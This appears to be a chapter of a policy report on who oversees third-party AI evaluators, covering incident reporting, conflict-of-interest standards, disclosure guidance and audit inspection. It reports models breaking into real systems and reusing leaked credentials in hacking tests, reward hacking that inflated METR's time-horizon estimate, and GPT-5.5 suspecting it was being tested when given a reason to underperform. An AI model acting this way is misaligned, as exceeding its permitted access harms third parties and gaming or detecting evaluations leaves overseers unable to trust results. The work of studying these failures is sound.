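Voluntary and mandatory reporting mostly complement each other. Voluntary reporting is better at finding mistakes and near misses that legislators didn't anticipate, while mandatory reporting is better for serious events that a company would rather hide. Neither is reliable if nobody checks for missing reports, as the hospital figures show.

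Voluntary and mandatory reporting can undermine each other. People would stop filing confidential reports if prosecutors could use every one against the person who filed it. But if filing a confidential report excused a company from its legal duty to report, companies would use the confidential system to hide their worst incidents. The FAA avoids both problems by limiting penalties for honest mistakes, excluding accidents from that protection, and leaving all other reporting duties in force. Legislators could take the same approach to AI and, as NHTSA does, specify which incidents trigger a mandatory report.

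## Who checks the evaluators

Outside evaluators can cause incidents too. In July 2026, two of them discovered that models they were testing had acted on the open internet without permission. Neither had to report this, because the American state laws and the EU AI Act put the duty to report on developers. The FRONTIER Act would have done the same.

### Tests that reached real systems

Irregular is a security firm that tests how well models can hack. In one test, it told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access and asked them to find hidden information in a simulated network. A set-up mistake had left internet access open, and the made-up target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into that site, then found and used credentials for running it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 4 August and attributed the break-in to a basic weakness in the site rather than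 a sophisticated escape.

Irregular had notified OpenAI on 29 July. Five days earlier Anthropic, an Irregular customer, had found its own three breaches in tests that Irregular hosted. Anthropic's search may have prompted Irregular's. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers, and Google's and Meta's models were among those that reached real systems in its tests, so one evaluator's mistakes affected several of the largest AI companies.

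Irregular paused the tests, began repairs and started writing a paper on how to contain models safely. It also investigated its own mistake. OpenAI relied on Irregular's unfinished audit when it said that nobody had identified damage beyond the website's own data.

UK AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its test began on 25 July on simulated networks, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The instructions listed which systems the agents could and could not attack, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In 122 runs the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. GPT-5.6 Sol once used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, and once made a server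 holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the set-up did not work.

UK AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That was faster than any developer's response in the cases described earlier. The institute published its own account and named the missing instructions as a possible cause, but it took six days to tell OpenAI. The public again has to rely for information on the organisation that made the mistake and a company that uses its tests.

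After these cases, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and incident notices. A developer has good reason to check these arrangements, since its own models do the damage. But it is an awkward supervisor, because it could also use one evaluator's lapse to justify giving all evaluators less access.

### Errors of measurement

An evaluator can contain its models well and still publish an inaccurate result. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook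 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

METR has also had to correct published figures. In March 2026 it revised the statistical assumptions behind its time-horizon estimates, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Two honest evaluators can agree on a score and both be wrong if the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would have raised their scores.

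Scores also depend on how much computing a test allows, as UK AISI warned about Mythos Preview. When the institute raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

### How weak science limits an audit

Evaluators are fairly open about how little their tests can prove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. She also thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex, because every added tool or agent is another source of variation.

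This problem is worse when models recognise tests. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it know that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. Apollo could not tell from the scores alone how the model would have behaved without that suspicion.

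This limits some parts of an audit more than others. An auditor can tell from Larkfield's records whether staff ran the virology test, left out any runs or filed an incident among the software bugs, even if the test itself is poor. But if nobody knows how a virology score relates to the help a model would give a real attacker, the auditor won't know either. Weak science would therefore affect the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit less than its adequacy assessment, which is the more important of the two.

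Evaluations are still worth having. Mallen thinks there is strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, and he could not have reached that view without tests. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, said evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety.

There is less evidence about auditing methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) found that few existing resources for evaluating AI had been shown to be usable or effective in practice. UK AISI, CAISI and other government bodies belong to a ten-member network that, according to NAAIMES (2026), has refocused on the science behind evaluations. The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. UK AISI lists among the members' open questions what evaluators should measure first, how much they should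 publish, and how uniform their reports should be.

### AEF-1, item by item

Evaluators have set their own standard through the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency, and evaluators following it publish a completed checklist with their reports. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman searched its conflict-of-interest rules for loopholes. The table draws on Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from NPR's report.

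| Subject | What AEF-1 asks | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Financial control by a rival developer |
| Ownership | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's | A donor's undisclosed stake in an AI company |
| Employment | Whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | A pending job offer, or a job or contract that has just ended |
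| Family | Shares held directly by a spouse or dependant | Shares held by a brother or sister |
| Time | At least 20 business days, which are often necessary | A shorter test, if the evaluator discloses it |

The checklist's employment question has already failed to reveal a conflict of interest. One of the people who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's disclosure page, so METR had told readers more than the question required, but another evaluator might not. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could copy that rule with almost no extra work. Many evaluators would have something to declare, but declaring a past job would not bar them from the work.

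A less obvious danger is that a developer's rival could control its assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

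He overstates his case in calling evaluations under AEF-1 "clearly captured". The standard's general rule requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, which, read honestly, would include a job offer. Still, a checklist is meant to spare readers from having to rely on the rule being read that way.

The row on time shows the standard working as intended. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. Readers can take this into account when judging the result, but OpenAI faced no penalty and SecureBio did not get the missing day. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

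AEF-1 was written mostly by people it governs. Stosz chairs the forum, and METR's staff contributed to both AEF-1 and *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In such a young field, hardly anyone else has the experience. But most of the gaps Bak-Coleman found concern evaluators' own staff, relatives and donors, where one would expect evaluators to be lenient with themselves.

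The forum has since asked for more. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
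- **Several evaluators:** Companies admit more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements.
- **Transparency:** Companies limit non-disclosure agreements and redactions, and let evaluators speak directly to the board.
- **Protection:** Companies do not retaliate with lawsuits, and evaluators' funding survives an unwelcome report.
- **Access:** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and can talk to staff one to one.

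Several current arrangements would fail these conditions. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so its safety work for Anthropic probably breaks the rule on other business. OpenAI's control over whom Apollo may interview hardly fits the last condition. The letter is not binding, and its signatories call for such conditions to be standardised and enforced.

### What a report should disclose

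Conflict-of-interest rules reveal who did a test, but a reader also needs to know how the evaluator did it. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI lists six things that a report should explain, subject to security and confidentiality:

- **The claim:** whether the test compares models, estimates the most a model can do, or checks its safeguards.
- **The content:** what the tasks involve, in enough detail to show which skills or failures they test.
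- **The system:** the model, its settings and safeguards, and the harness, meaning the software that lets it use tools and keep track of its work.
- **The budget:** how many attempts, tokens and hours the model had, and what they cost.
- **The elicitation:** what the evaluator did to draw out the model's best performance.
- **The validity checks:** whether the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance and answers the model had already seen, and how any such cases changed the score.

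The last item would have exposed Larkfield's original mistake by requiring Larkfield to report how many virology questions its model had refused to answer. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, adds that evaluators should explain why they developed a test and in which contexts its results apply.

OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable if evaluators want to measure the most a model can do, since a weaker tool would understate it, but a company should not have the final say on how its evaluators work. OpenAI also says in a footnote that its guidance does not settle how to evaluate misalignment, which Apollo and METR are now studying inside the company.

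### Independence policies and second evaluators

Some evaluators publish rules for themselves. Transluce has an independence and transparency policy, and SecureBio applies its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, to every assessment. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". But evaluators can rewrite their own policies, just as developers can rewrite their safety frameworks.

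A second evaluator who repeats part of the work is a stronger check. In Gujarat, unannounced repeat measurements were part of the reform that made auditors more truthful. For AI, a second evaluator could fairly cheaply rerun a random tenth of the first evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, or reread a sample of the transcripts to see whether the first evaluator had missed any cheating by the model.

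Nobody routinely checks evaluators' work on frontier models. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so none will repeat another's work. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research has accelerated would be a good candidate for a second opinion, because METR's staff disagreed about it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A second team would need inside access too, because of Anthropic's redactions.

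Repeating an evaluation can still miss errors if both teams use the same faulty benchmark or use the same AI model to read their transcripts. After confirming the original score, the second evaluator should therefore change something important, such as the tasks or the harness.

### Licences and the supply of auditors

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat that the Commerce Department will revoke a bad verifier's licence. The bill's yearly review of the auditor market would compare the number of verifiers with demand but would not assess their work.

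Revoking a licence is a severe penalty, so it may be hard to use. If only three organisations held licences, cancelling one could leave a developer with nobody to assess it, and the department would be tempted to overlook poor work. A range of smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be more credible. The department could not use revocation against compliance auditors, who would need no licence.

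Officials also need evidence of how a verifier reached its verdict. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The same applies to oversight of verifiers, because an inspector who arrives a year later can learn little if the verifier kept only the final report.

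### What inspecting financial auditors achieved

American accounting firms used to review each other. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave a favourable review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The act also barred firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. That rule would probably apply to Accenture's position at Anthropic.

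Every year the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick audits, read the working papers and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They publish many of the faults they find, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so the firms it inspects cannot cut its budget.

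There is decent evidence that inspections help. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, which let Phillip Lamoreaux compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The comparison is imperfect because countries that admit inspectors may also differ from the others in other ways. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

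Inspections have not made audits reliable. In 2023, two decades after the board began work, inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they examined lacked sufficient evidence, up from 40% the year before. Inspectors choose risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better.

An AI inspectorate would have a harder job than one that checks financial auditors. Financial auditors work to detailed accounting rules, and when a company has to restate its profits, that reveals that an earlier audit missed something. AI evaluators have no settled rules, and a wrong verdict on catastrophic risk might come to light only through a catastrophe, if at all. At first, inspectors could more usefully check how an evaluator did its work than whether its verdict was right. They could check whether it read the transcripts, recorded failed runs, isolated its test environment and declared its staff's job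 negotiations. Such an inspection could catch faults like Irregular's open connection.

### Who checks the last checker

Inspectors also need oversight. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its partners used the lists to revise the files for those audits. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. The scheme came to light after someone inside the firm reported it.

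The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the oversight board, and Congress supervises the commission. Overseers in each additional layer would know less about the original audit than those in the layer below. Each layer would also compete for the same few experts, and the AI field has almost none to spare.

Letting people with different interests check the same work is more practical. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents because it was defending its own systems. Anthropic found the fault in Irregular's tests because it was worried about its own models. Bak-Coleman had no access to any AI company and found METR's conflict of interest because METR had published it. A rival evaluator, a victim, a journalist or an employee can catch an evaluator's error without being more trustworthy than the evaluator.

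Outsiders can only check an evaluator's work using the evidence they are allowed to see. When evidence has to stay secret, as with much of METR's work at Anthropic, the check has to come from a second evaluator with the same access or from an authority that can demand the evidence.
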